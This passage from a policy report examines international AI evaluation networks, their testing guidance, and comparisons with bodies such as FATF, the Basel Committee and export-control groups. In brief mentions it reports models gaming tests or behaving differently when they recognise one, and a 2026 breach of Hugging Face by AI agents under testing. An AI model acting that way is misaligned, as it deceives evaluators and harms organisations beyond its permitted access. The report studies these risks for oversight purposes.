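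The American account of the paper has a more political tone. NIST, the standards agency that houses the American institute, calls the consensus preliminary in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) and says it reflects much of the institute's own work. It adds that the institute participates to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Nothing in the eight principles is specifically American, but this language may make a government that wants to stay neutral between Washington and Beijing more reluctant to adopt them.

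### The July 2026 guidance

Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed a longer document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in time for their July 2026 meeting in Seoul. It is meant for evaluators inside and outside the Network. It covers tests that a program or another model can mark and assumes the evaluator will use an existing benchmark.

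Suppose the health ministry of Tanzania, which is not a member, wants to know whether a model can answer nurses' questions about medicine doses in Kiswahili. Following the guidance, it would:

1. Write down the decision that the test will inform, in this case whether clinics may use the model.
2. Define exactly what it is measuring, such as correct doses of common medicines, and what it is leaving out.
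3. Look for a suitable benchmark, read some of the questions, and check their difficulty and whether the developer may have trained the model on them.
4. Write prompts like those nurses would type, and mark every model by the same rules.
5. Improve the prompts on one set of questions and keep another set for the final score.
6. Do a small trial run first, then the full one, and keep the complete logs along with the model's version and settings.
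7. Read the transcripts for bugs, cheating and signs that the model knew it was being tested.

A new team is most likely to make mistakes at step 5. If the ministry keeps rewriting its prompt until the model does well on a set of questions, the model's score on those questions will be too high. The guidance suggests using two to five questions for early experiments, 70 to 80 per cent for improving the prompt and the rest for the final score. With 500 questions, the ministry might use 5, 375 and 120.

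If the model then got 96 of the last 120 right, its score would be 80 per cent, but its true rate could be from about 72 to 86. The ministry couldn't be confident that a rival scoring 85 was any better. The guidance calls its percentages a rule of thumb, so the ministry could keep more questions for the final score. It could also find a longer test.

The ministry might not find a suitable test, because a benchmark on medicine doses in Kiswahili may not exist and the guidance does not explain how to build one. The guidance also leaves out how to interpret results, so it can't help the ministry decide whether 80 per cent is good enough for a clinic. It does not cover agents or attempts to break safeguards either, which were the main subjects of the second and third exercises. The members have therefore written up the simplest part of what they learned, although they plan to work on agents next.

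Three members have also published papers on the open questions that UK AISI summarises in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Singapore's paper covers testing whole products. Canada argues for openness about methods, except where details would help attackers or let developers train on the test. France advises evaluators with little money to ask first which results would change a decision, and to begin with cheap tests that show whether longer ones are worthwhile. This would help the Tanzanian ministry, which could start with 50 questions and stop there if the model got half the doses wrong.

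### What a non-member would still need

Tanzania would already have much of the material it needs to start. The Kiswahili prompts from the second exercise are public, as is Moonshot, the Singaporean software that ran them. Both models in that exercise and the one in the pilot were open to anyone. With enough staff and computers, a non-member could repeat most of what the members did together.

Finding the staff would be harder. The report on the agent exercise credits 70 contributors, and even Australia relied on researchers from five outside organisations, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*. A single test of medicine doses would need far fewer people. A nurse who speaks Kiswahili could check the 120 final answers in four hours, at two minutes each. But the ministry would also need someone to write the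 code, choose the settings and notice when a scoring program had discarded correct answers.

Computing power is a smaller obstacle for tests of this size. Adan and colleagues studied twelve African evaluation projects and found that Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, had used about 20 hours of processing on high-end chips for one study of speech recognition. A South African team with no outside funding tested models on university hardware and rented machines. The difficulty was keeping the work going, because all twelve projects relied on temporary resources such as grants or free credits from technology companies. A ministry needs longer-lasting support because it has to repeat its tests whenever a developer updates the model.

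The ministry would still need the developer's consent to access anything beyond the released model that customers use. None of the African benchmarking projects recorded access to an unreleased model, so their evidence came too late to affect a release.

Kenya's experience shows that membership wouldn't automatically solve these problems. Kenyan staff reviewed the Kiswahili answers in the second exercise and wrote ten fraud tasks for the third, but Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenyan staff ran a model in any exercise. The institutes that led each exercise ran the models and built the analysis tools. Singapore's judges were particularly unreliable in Kiswahili. The study recommends that each participant get direct access to the models, lead at least one part of the testing, and be free to publish separately.

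This evidence is limited because the study relies on published documents, which may describe the leaders' work more fully than anyone else's. The documents don't show Canada, a rich country, running a model either, and Canada and Kenya may both have chosen their roles. Still, the exercises did more to give Kenya a say in what to test than to make it able to run the tests, and a non-member that only reads the reports gets neither benefit.

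It is also unclear whether anyone outside the Network is using its methods. The British institute's July announcement names no non-member government, standards body or international organisation that had adopted the guidance, but the two were published together, so there had been little time for anyone to adopt it. Adan and her colleagues used the published reports, but to study the Network rather than to test a model. The Paris Call's planned public repository could make the methods easier to find, if the signatories build it.

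The UN's Scientific Panel could cite the members' work, and the OECD could build the eight principles into a reporting form, but neither would show that outsiders can reproduce the tests. To show that, a non-member would have to run a test and compare its scores with the Network's. Tanzania could try this with the Kiswahili prompts, though it would first have to ask Singapore which of the two models was Model A.

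## Whether small bodies have fed or displaced wider ones

No government outside the Network has yet shown that it can use the Network's methods, and the Network is only two years old. Older small bodies in finance, climate and trade have had longer to affect the wider bodies around them. The G7 started a group against money laundering, and more than 200 countries and territories now promise to follow its rules. Eleven parties spent over two years negotiating a treaty against counterfeit goods, but only Japan ratified it.

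A small body feeds a wider one if the wider one takes up its work, and displaces it if decisions, staff or money move away from the wider one. It can also fail and leave the wider body largely unchanged. Four facts about each small body help explain these different results: who founded it, what formal tie it had to a wider body, whether its rules spread, and what excluded states said or did.

### Rules against money laundering

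G7 leaders created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to stop drug traffickers from using banks. It began with 15 countries and the European Commission, and in 1990 it published forty recommendations. Under the current version, a bank asked to accept $200,000 in cash for a company's account must find out who really owns the company, keep a record and report the payment to the authorities if it looks suspicious.

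The FATF built on a universal treaty, a 1988 UN convention that required its parties to make laundering drug money a crime. In its early recommendations, the FATF told countries to carry out the convention. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank later began using the FATF's standards in their own assessments of countries. A few years after that, in resolution 1617 of July 2005, the UN Security Council "strongly urged" all member states to implement the standards.

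Part of the FATF's influence comes from persuasion. Nine regional bodies bring in countries that don't belong to the central group. In a mutual evaluation, assessors from several countries read another country's laws, interview its officials and bankers, and rate both the laws and how well they work. The country can respond to the draft report before the members adopt it. An official from a small Caribbean state might therefore help assess a neighbour and learn what assessors will look for in the official's own country.

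The FATF also relies on pressure. In 2000 it published a list of 15 "non-cooperative" countries and territories, none of which was a member, and by the end of 2001 it had listed 23. Members told their banks to take extra care with customers there. If the extra checks cost more than the account earns, a New York bank has reason to drop a small client bank in Nauru even without an order to do so. The FATF now keeps a "grey list" of countries that have agreed to fix their failings under closer monitoring. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in an IMF working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), that a country's capital inflows fall by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP when it is added to that list.

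The political scientist Julia Morse found in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) that governments listed by the FATF criminalised terrorist financing sooner than other governments did. Listed governments also complained that a body they didn't belong to was judging them. Their objections had some effect at the IMF, where developing countries have seats on the board. The IMF and the World Bank agreed in 2002 to try out the FATF's standards on condition that the FATF start no new round of listing during the trial. The FATF resumed public listing later in the decade.

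It is less clear that better laws stopped much laundering. The FATF reported in 2022 that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactory laws and rules, up from 36 per cent in 2012, but it rated their results much lower. To test conduct directly for *Global Shell Games* (2012), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as consultants and sent more than 7,000 emails to firms in over 180 countries, asking to set up a company. Nearly half of the firms that replied did not ask for proper identification. Firms in tax havens, the main targets of the lists, followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries, which suggests that the FATF's founders had changed other countries' conduct more than their own.

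### Rules for banks

The central bank governors of the G10, a group of rich economies, set up the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in 1974, after German regulators closed a bank called Herstatt. The bank had taken in German marks but had not yet paid out the dollars it owed in New York. The governors wanted supervisors to stop such failures from spreading across borders.

Its best-known rule, from 1988, requires a bank to have capital equal to at least 8 per cent of its assets, weighted by risk, to absorb losses. If a bank has lent $100 million to companies and $100 million to home buyers, the company loans count in full and the home loans count at half. Its weighted assets are therefore $150 million, and it needs at least $12 million of capital.

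Pressure helped produce this rule even among the committee's members. In 1987 the United States and Britain agreed on a common standard and suggested they might apply it to foreign banks in their markets. Japanese banks held less capital and needed to keep their access to New York and London. The committee's twelve countries reached their agreement the next year.

More than 100 countries adopted some version of the rule, although the committee had no legal power over any of them. This was partly the result of persuasion. Officials from non-members such as Chile, China, Mexico and Thailand helped to draft the committee's 1997 core principles for supervisors. But regulators also knew that the IMF and the World Bank would assess them against those principles, and that foreign investors might read the results. *The Political Economy of Bank Regulation in Developing Countries* (Emily Jones et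 al., 2020) found that regulators in poorer countries often adopted complex Basel rules to reassure foreigners, even when simpler rules would have suited their banks better. Some then enforced the rules weakly. Ethiopia, which kept foreign banks out, had less reason to reassure foreigners and largely stayed with the older rules.

Countries outside the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision had no vote in it for 35 years. That changed after the 2008 financial crisis, which had started in the founding members' own banks. The leaders of the G20, a wider forum, told bodies that set financial standards to review their membership. In response, the committee admitted 14 new members in 2009, including Brazil, China and India, and more than doubled in size.

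The evidence on conduct is better than it is for money laundering, but still mixed. *Capital Requirements and Bank Behaviour* (Patricia Jackson and colleagues, 1999) found that the average capital ratio of large G10 banks rose from 9.3 per cent in 1988 to 11.2 per cent in 1996. It couldn't establish how much of the increase the rule had caused, and banks were already finding ways to take more risk without holding more capital. The founders also did not always follow their own later rules. The committee's assessors rated China's version of the post-crisis standard "compliant" in 2013 and the European Union's "materially non-compliant" in 2014.

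### Two groups that left little behind

The Asia-Pacific Partnership on Clean Development and Climate should have worked, if having the right members is what matters. Australia, China, India, Japan, South Korea and the United States launched it in January 2006, and Canada joined in 2007. Together they produced about half of the world's greenhouse gases, so the group came close to Naím's magic number. It had no formal tie to the UN climate convention, but its founders said it would complement the convention's Kyoto Protocol, not replace it. Critics doubted that claim because the American and Australian governments had refused to ratify the protocol. The European Commission said a technology pact was no substitute for the protocol.

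The Partnership set no targets for emissions. Officials and companies met in eight task forces, on subjects such as steel, cement and power generation, to compare equipment and practices. An engineer might learn at another country's power station how to burn less coal. Australia ratified Kyoto after a change of government in 2007, and the Partnership closed in 2011. Some of its industrial work moved to another small energy group. The same countries kept taking part in the UN talks, so the Partnership doesn't seem to have displaced them, and it gave negotiators there little to adopt.

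Japan and the United States led the negotiations for the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA). The other negotiators included the European Union, Canada, Mexico and Morocco. They wanted stricter enforcement of copyrights and trademarks than they could get in the World Trade Organization or the World Intellectual Property Organization, where developing countries resisted it. ACTA would have had its own committee, with no formal tie to either organisation. Other countries could have applied to join later, on terms set by the committee.

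Negotiators of the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA) published no official draft until April 2010, almost two years after talks began. At the WTO that June, China and India objected that the agreement could upset the balance in existing trade rules and obstruct shipments of generic medicines. But opponents inside the negotiating countries did more to stop it. After large street protests in Europe, the European Parliament rejected the treaty in July 2012 by 478 votes to 39, with 165 abstentions. ACTA received only one of the six ratifications it needed to take effect.

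The Basel Committee also drafted its rules in private, so secrecy alone can't explain the result. Bank supervisors could apply much of what they agreed using powers they already had at home, while ACTA's negotiators had to ask legislatures to approve a finished text that voters thought might affect their internet access and medicines. The Network's guidance on testing is closer to the Basel case, since an institute can change how it tests without a vote in parliament, but a common rule on when to block a model would be closer to ACTA.

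### The Global Partnership on AI

One small AI body, the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), began as an independent organization and has already been absorbed. Canada wanted an AI equivalent of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), through which governments and scientists jointly assess climate research. France took up the idea, and at the 2019 Biarritz summit every G7 member except the United States backed it. According to Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024), the United States reversed its position in 2020, partly to shape the new body and partly to build a coalition to isolate China. GPAI began that year with 15 members, including India and Singapore.

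The OECD hosted GPAI's secretariat from the start, but centres in Montreal and Paris organised the working groups. Other members felt the two founders were in control. They also found it almost impossible to pay for the work, because one government can't easily give money to another government's centre. GPAI had attracted members by telling them contributions would be small or voluntary, so its income was uncertain and its staff kept leaving. Brookings estimates that a new international body needs at least $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years.

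GPAI's experts and governments also disagreed about its purpose. Many experts expected to recommend policy, but governments, including the United States and some large European countries, wanted them to supply practical tools and leave policy to officials. While they argued, the OECD produced a definition of AI, a way to classify AI systems and a project to track incidents. The OECD was the wider body, but it had a settled budget and staff and did more of the useful work, even though supporters of small groups expect them to be quicker.

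GPAI was better at recruiting, and grew to 29 members, including Argentina, Brazil and Senegal. Its merger with the OECD's AI work, announced in July 2024, brought in six more countries from outside the OECD, for a total of 44. GPAI's experts also joined the OECD's own expert network. GPAI therefore fed the wider body mainly by adding experts and member countries. Brookings expected the merger to solve GPAI's problems with money and influence, but made that forecast only two months after the announcement.

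The OECD is also far from universal, and China never joined GPAI. The clearest example of AI rules reaching China from a smaller group is the OECD's 2019 AI principles, which Brookings traces to G7 meetings in 2016 and 2017. The G20, which includes China, based its own principles on them the same year. Both sets were general statements that AI should be safe, fair and accountable, and a government could accept all of them without changing how it tested AI systems.

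### Two scientific reports

The International AI Safety Report began at the Bletchley summit. Britain commissioned it with the support of 28 countries and the European Union, and chose the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead it. The report summarises research on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI and how well safeguards work. It is a small body's product in the sense that one government set it up and a few dozen helped. International AI Safety Report (2026) announced the second edition in February, which involved more than 100 experts and an advisory panel with nominees from over 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN.

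By then the UN was setting up its own Scientific Panel, with Bengio as one of two co-chairs. Governments would soon have two regular reports on AI risk, with Bengio leading one and co-leading the other.

Before the Panel existed, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) suggested how to avoid duplication. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, they argued that no single report could be quick, rigorous, broad and politically accepted at once. At the IPCC, for example, representatives of 195 governments approve the summary of each report line by line. This makes it hard for them to dismiss the findings later, but a full cycle usually takes five to seven years. AI changes too fast for that, but a report written quickly by independent scientists would give most governments no part in it.

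Pouget and colleagues proposed two reports. The UN would publish a broad one every few years, covering benefits as well as risks, and governments would be deeply involved in writing it. A separate group of scientists would assess the risks of advanced AI at least once a year. The UN could formally request the scientists' report as an input, and the two teams could share advisers and staff. Neither team would wait for the other to publish. They advised the UN against a purely scientist-led process, because its report might be less informative about advanced AI than a specialist one and still lack governments' support.

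The UN chose something close to the model they had advised against. The Panel reports every year, and its findings don't need government approval. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that his bloc wanted governments to give the Panel some administrative guidance and to have a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries firmly opposed any channel for governments to influence the Panel. Their opposition made the Panel more like the Safety Report, and so more likely to duplicate its work.

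Bengio defended the Panel's independence at the launch of its preliminary report in July. He said that facts get distorted when people mix them with preferences, and gave the political wrangling over the IPCC's summary as an example (United Nations, *Hybrid briefing by the UN Secretary-General*). This is a good reason to keep diplomats away from the drafting, but it doesn't explain why the world needs a second independent report on the same risks.

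The United Nations says no existing body does the Panel's job, and contrasts the Panel with "one-off reports or time-limited initiatives". That phrase doesn't fit the Safety Report, which had produced two full editions and two interim updates by the time the Panel first met in March 2026. But the Panel has a General Assembly mandate, which the Safety Report lacks. Pouget and colleagues also noted that Britain alone had set the procedures for the Safety Report's first edition and that most of the countries involved were rich. The Panel's members come from 37 countries, including Burkina Faso, Iran, Pakistan and Russia.

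The two reports show some division of labour. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI devotes much of its preliminary report to subjects outside the Safety Report's focus on risk, such as forecasting crop failures and teaching mathematics. It reports that AI has helped to screen more than 600,000 people in India for an eye disease caused by diabetes, and that this saved patients' sight where clinics could follow up. This information would be more useful to a health minister choosing what to buy than a further account of cyberattacks.

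The two reports overlap heavily on risks. Both cover deepfakes, AI-assisted hacking, biological weapons and models that behave differently when they recognise a test, and both leave policy recommendations to others. The Panel's first thematic brief, announced in September in the UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), assessed the summer's breach of the software company Hugging Face by AI agents that OpenAI was testing. The breach was a natural choice given the news, but loss of control is also central to the Safety Report's remit, and the Panel could have chosen a subject that the Safety Report does not cover.

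The Panel's preliminary report also cites the earlier Safety Report when discussing AI's medal-winning scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, how far assurances of safety depend on developers' goodwill, and the difficulty of controlling models that anyone can download. In this respect, the small body's work fed into the universal body's, without any formal agreement between them.

Shared people probably helped. The German researcher Bernhard Schölkopf sits on the Panel and is credited in the second interim update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Members of Mila, the Quebec institute that Bengio founded, contributed to the Panel's report, and Mila staff served in the Safety Report's secretariat alongside Britain's AI Security Institute. Such overlap, which Pouget and colleagues had recommended, helps the two bodies coordinate with little effort. But when their reports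 agree, a government shouldn't treat them as two independent opinions.

The repetition may still be politically useful. A government that distrusts a British-run report might accept the same finding from a panel appointed by the General Assembly. Maria Ressa, the Panel's other co-chair, described its preliminary report as usable "in Washington and Beijing and Manila". She also called it the minimum that all 40 members agreed on, although the report itself claims only broad agreement and states that members aren't expected to endorse every point. The Safety Report, which has more experts and a narrower subject, may be more useful to readers who want to know where scientists disagree about advanced AI.

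So far neither report has displaced the other. The UK government (2025) said it would provide the Safety Report's secretariat until participating countries agreed on a long-term international home, and British staff still filled that role for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Pouget and colleagues had considered the network of AI safety institutes, the OECD and the non-governmental International Science Council as possible homes, and rated the network weakest on global inclusiveness.

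The decision will get harder in 2027, when the UN Scientific Panel on AI (2026) plans to publish its first comprehensive report. Britain could reasonably ask why it should keep paying for another report. If it stopped, the universal body would have displaced the smaller one, the reverse of what critics fear. The UN would then have to replace the British institute's technical staff. It might struggle to do so, because the Panel's experts meet mostly online, and Oweke describes the UN agencies that support them as rivals for mandates and money.

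### What the six cases have in common

| | Founders | Formal tie to a wider body | What spread | Excluded states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FATF | The G7 | Security Council endorsement; use by the IMF and World Bank | Laws in most countries; conduct changed less | Objected to the lists, but many changed their laws |
| Basel Committee | G10 central bank governors | IMF and World Bank assess countries against its principles | Capital rules in over 100 countries | Adopted rules without a vote; 14 members joined in 2009 |
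| Asia-Pacific Partnership | Six governments | None | Some industrial know-how | The EU called it no substitute for Kyoto |
| ACTA | Japan and the United States, with nine other parties | None | Only Japan ratified it | China and India objected at the WTO |
| GPAI | Canada and France, with 13 other members | OECD secretariat, then merger in 2024 | Members and experts moved to the OECD | China never joined |
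| International AI Safety Report | Britain, with 28 countries and the EU | None, though the UN nominates an adviser | The UN Panel cites it | Developing countries sought more say for governments in the UN Panel |

Small bodies don't always draw work away from wider ones, because the Security Council, the IMF and the OECD all took up work that had started elsewhere. But a small group that writes rules first can't assume other countries will adopt them, as ACTA's negotiators found.

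The bodies in the table with the strongest formal ties to wider ones had the most lasting results, but the order of events doesn't support the idea that the ties caused them. The Security Council endorsed the FATF's standards 15 years after the first version, when many countries had already begun to adopt them. Wider bodies may prefer to endorse rules that are already spreading. The FATF's tie to the IMF still mattered in one way, because it gave developing countries on the IMF's board a chance to bargain over the lists.

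Six cases can't show how often small bodies succeed. These six were included because people have written about them, and short-lived groups leave few records. Including export-control groups or the nuclear operators' association might change the pattern. The two bodies whose rules spread worldwide are both in finance, where members' banks can cut outsiders off from dollars, so these cases can't show how far the rules would have spread by persuasion alone.

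The cases also can't show whether small bodies prevent stronger universal ones from developing. Without the Basel Committee, governments might have created a bank regulator in which every country had a vote, or they might have created nothing.

### Where AI is different

Few AI evaluators have powers comparable to those of bank supervisors, who license banks and can demand to see their books. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that private companies produced 91 per cent of notable AI models in 2025, and that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Developers also set their own thresholds for when a model is too dangerous to release.

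This limits what an AI version of the FATF could do. Its assessors could visit Kenya or Canada, read the law and check whether the national institute followed common testing methods. A good rating would show that the institute was competent, but the institute might never have examined the models that Kenyans and Canadians use. Listing a country as deficient would also put pressure on the wrong party if a foreign developer had refused access. The assessors would need governments to give institutes the kind of power over developers that supervisors have over banks.

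The FATF and the Basel Committee also had far more time. The FATF's standards took 15 years to reach the Security Council after their first version. The instruction to find out who owns an account has stayed useful for more than thirty years, whereas an AI test can become too easy in one or two. Top scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that experts wrote to be very hard for AI, rose from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months. The Panel also cites a finding that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, the tasks become three to eight times longer in a year.

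Both annual scientific reports have had to be supplemented with faster publications. According to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, the Safety Report said in 2025 that AI was moving too fast for one report a year, so it began publishing updates. The Panel can issue thematic briefs, and it released an unedited version of its assessment of the Hugging Face breach within months. Oweke points out that such briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports.

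If a wider body adopted one of the Network's tests and then took years to persuade its members to use it, every new model could probably pass the test by then. The body would do better to adopt a procedure under which the institutes replace tests as models improve and explain each change. Most countries would then be agreeing to tests they had not seen, so they would have more reason to want a part in writing them.

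## Who may join, and on what test

A government would have to join the Network to help write its tests, but it is unclear how it could. In 2024, Adan and colleagues described the Network as a group of separate bodies rather than a body in its own right, with no written rule on who was eligible. UK AISI listed the same ten members when the Network met in Seoul in July 2026.

Making it easier to join would give more countries a say, but members may then be less willing to share information with one another. Members would also have to decide whether they all have the same rights, how many must approve a new member, who handles administration, and how to deal with the companies whose models they test.

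### Three admission tests

Suppose the members considered three possible tests for applicants:

- The country has a public institute that evaluates AI models.
- The country hosts a frontier developer.
- The government accepts binding confidentiality, a legal promise not to pass on what other members tell it.

Britain easily passes the institute test. India probably does too. It announced an AI safety institute in January 2025, although the institute spreads much of its work among universities and other partners. Kenya is a harder case because Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?*, a survey from before the February 2025 Paris summit, records that Kenya had announced an institute but not that it had opened one. Adan and colleagues found no official national institute in China in 2024, but an academy within a Chinese ministry was already evaluating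 models. Bahrain, which signed the Paris Call, has no publicly known institute.

China passes the developer test, while Kenya, India and Bahrain fail it. Britain passes if Google DeepMind, which is headquartered in London but American-owned, counts as a British developer.

The confidentiality test depends on what terms each government would sign, and no one has publicly proposed any to these five. Suppose the other four accept but China refuses because the terms would let other members inspect how it stores test files.

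| | Has an institute | Hosts a frontier developer | Accepts confidentiality (assumed) | In the Network now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Yes | Yes, counting Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes |
| Kenya | Announced | No | Yes | Yes |
| India | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| China | Only if the ministry's academy counts | Yes | No | No |
| Bahrain | None known | No | Yes | No |

Britain and India pass a strict institute test, and Kenya and China also pass a generous one. Britain and China pass the developer test, and everyone except China passes the confidentiality test. If applicants had to pass all three, only Britain would qualify. None of these rules produces the current position, in which Britain and Kenya are members and the other three are not, so the founders must have considered other things, such as having an African member.

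The institute test favours countries that can contribute to the work, the developer test favours governments that can act on the results, and the confidentiality test favours those that others can trust with secrets. Bahrain, for example, could pass the confidentiality test even if it employed no evaluators.

The institute test would exclude fewer countries if more countries built institutes. The Straits Times' *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must to build trust* reports that in October 2026 the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, called on every nation to build a minimum safety infrastructure, whether it develops, borrows or buys its models. He cited Singapore's institute as an example to follow.

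### Tiers, votes and office work

Members could offer different kinds of membership rather than set a single pass mark. Adan and colleagues proposed three. Core members, with established institutes and strong cybersecurity, would vote, lead working groups and see everything the Network shared. Associate members, whose work on AI safety was just starting, would join working groups and see some of the shared material, but not vote. Observers, including companies, universities and international organisations, would advise on particular projects.

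Separate tiers for core and associate members would let in more countries, but Kenya might have lost its equal status. It had only announced its institute, so it fitted the description of an associate better than that of a core member. Under the present arrangement Kenya keeps its formal status, although the joint exercises already had informal tiers, since a few institutes ran the models and the others mostly supplied prompts and reviewers.

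Outsiders have also attended the Network's meetings. Industry leaders and civil society organisations joined the members in Seoul in 2026, and UK AISI describes exchanges with researchers and industry in San Diego in 2025. These guests resembled the observers in the 2024 plan, but being invited to one meeting does not entitle a guest to attend the next.

The plan would give votes only to core members, without specifying how many votes a decision needs. In practice, members seem to choose which projects to join, since the agent exercise went ahead without the United States. This works for projects because a member can skip any it dislikes, but it doesn't settle who should join the whole group.

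Getting every member's consent to admit a new one becomes harder as a group grows. If each existing member has a 95 per cent chance of accepting an applicant, and they decide independently, a group of ten will admit it about 60 per cent of the time and a group of 48 about 9 per cent of the time. If seven votes out of ten were enough, the applicant would almost certainly get in. Governments confer and copy one another, so these figures are only a rough guide.

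But a majority vote can't make any member share. If seven members admitted a country that the United States distrusted, the American institute could stay in the Network and share less with the other members. All ten would then be limited to what the most suspicious member was willing to show the newcomer, unless members shared some material in smaller groups.

Adan and colleagues suggested that a small secretariat do the administrative work, with permanent British and American representatives and one to three rotating places. They also mentioned placing the secretariat inside one institute, hosting it at the OECD or the UN, or rotating the work each year as the G7 does. The British and American institutes did most of this work informally in 2024. The arrangement has been closest to the single-institute option since December 2025, when the UK government announced Britain's role as Network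 Coordinator.

When one government funds the group, other members save money and avoid a long argument over who pays. But the group then depends on that government's budget, and the same government can do much of the drafting. The 2024 paper recommended joint funding for this reason, eventually with contributions based partly on the size of each economy. Joint funds could also pay for members that can't afford to take part, which would probably help Kenya more than a vote would.

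### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

Two export-control groups have for decades decided whom to admit while operating beside treaties open to nearly every country. One is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on conditions for selling nuclear materials and equipment. It began after India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Seven supplier countries started meeting in London the following year. The group grew to 48 governments, which decide by consensus.

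The group works alongside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted international inspections. Since 1992 the group's rules have generally allowed reactor sales to a country not recognised as a nuclear-weapon state only if inspectors can check all its nuclear material. India never signed the treaty and kept its weapons programme closed to inspectors, so it could buy very little.

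The United States wanted the group to exempt India from the rule. India agreed to separate its civilian and military facilities and open the civilian ones to inspection. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the members that resisted an exemption, but they gave way after India repeated its promise not to test nuclear weapons again and Washington pressed hard for a deal. The group granted the exemption on 6 September 2008. India could now buy reactors and fuel, but it had no vote on the conditions of sale.

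India applied for membership in May 2016, and Pakistan, which also has nuclear weapons and never signed the treaty, applied soon afterwards. The group lists treaty membership among the factors to consider, but doesn't treat it as an absolute requirement. At a meeting in Seoul that June, China insisted on treaty membership and wanted members to agree on criteria for all non-signatories before considering any of them. Some other governments also had reservations. The group didn't admit India then, and its later discussions didn't produce a consensus either.

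China had a principled argument against admitting India, because doing so would have weakened the link between the group and the treaty. It also had a strategic reason, since India is its rival and Pakistan is its partner. If India had joined first, India could have kept Pakistan out permanently.

The same consensus rule therefore led to opposite results. In 2008 the reluctant members were small countries that found it hard to resist pressure from Washington, whereas in 2016 one of them was China. Every member has a formal veto, but it is much more useful to a government that can withstand the pressure not to use it.

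### The Australia Group

The Australia Group tries to keep exporters from helping anyone make chemical or biological weapons. Australia proposed it after UN investigators confirmed in 1984 that chemical weapons had been used in the Iran-Iraq War. Iraq had bought some of the ingredients from Western companies. Fifteen governments and the European Commission first met in Brussels in June 1985. The group now has 42 countries and the European Union as members, decides by consensus, and has no founding treaty. Australia provides the chair and the secretariat, much as Britain now coordinates the Network.

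Members keep common lists of chemicals, germs and equipment that need an export licence. If one member refuses a sale, any other member that receives a similar order is supposed to consult it before approving. This stops a buyer from trying one country after another until one agrees.

The Australia Group operates alongside the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. Both treaties ban weapons and commit their members to protecting peaceful trade and scientific exchange. Suppose an Iranian factory orders thiodiglycol, which is used in ink but can also be made into mustard gas. Although Iran belongs to the chemical treaty and accepts its inspections, a member of the Australia Group could still refuse the export licence because it doubts that the factory will use the chemical peacefully.

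Iran and others in the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries, have long called such controls discriminatory. They argue that a country that complies with a treaty shouldn't face extra restrictions written by a group it doesn't belong to, and that all the treaty's members should negotiate any controls together. Members of the export-control group reply that the treaties also forbid them to help anyone acquire these weapons, and that they use export licences to comply.

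In August 1992, as negotiators were finishing the Chemical Weapons Convention, Australia told them on behalf of the Australia Group that its members would review their export controls, aiming to remove them for countries that fully complied with the treaty. This helped win support for the treaty. But members kept their common control lists, and non-aligned countries have cited the broken expectation ever since. Nearly every country still joined the treaty, so the group hardly reduced its membership, though it did cause a lasting dispute among the countries that joined.

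India had long criticised export-control clubs of this kind, but it joined the Australia Group in January 2018, after joining the groups for missile technology and conventional arms in the previous two years. China belongs to none of these three and had no vote on India's entry. The comparison with the nuclear group is imperfect, because India belongs to both the chemical and the biological treaty, so the main objection it faced in the nuclear group did not apply. Even so, countries that join a consensus-based group early can decide who joins later.

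### Whether to admit China

The main argument for admitting China to the Network is that Chinese companies build some of the world's most capable models and only Beijing can give those companies orders. If Chinese evaluators helped write the tests, their government might accept the results. Adan and colleagues also expected a broader membership to reduce the risk of countries adopting incompatible rules.

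Admitting a rival country carries risks, because some of what evaluators know would be useful to it. Testers look for ways to get the best possible performance from a model to find out how dangerous it could be, and the same techniques could help a competitor get more from its own models. Results from tests of cyberattack capabilities can affect national security. Companies might also stop cooperating with the British and American institutes if they thought their test results would reach Beijing.

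These objections are stronger for private exchanges than for the work the Network has published. The joint exercises used models that anyone could download, and the July 2026 guidance is public, so excluding China from that work protects very little. Members would have a much better reason to exclude China if they began to share unreleased models or secret test questions.

Adan and colleagues suggested two compromises. China could become an associate member and attend only some meetings, as its representatives did at Bletchley Park. Or the members could invite Chinese scientists and research institutions as observers. The Shanghai AI Lab, for example, had developed a widely used evaluation platform and a benchmark that includes questions about biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Under either arrangement, China would not have a vote on later applicants, which it does have in the Nuclear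 Suppliers Group.

Britain has already included China in a related project. The UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety expert advisory panel members* lists Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, along with nominees from India, Brazil and Chile, none of which belongs to the Network. The panel advises on a report about published research, so its members have few secrets to protect.

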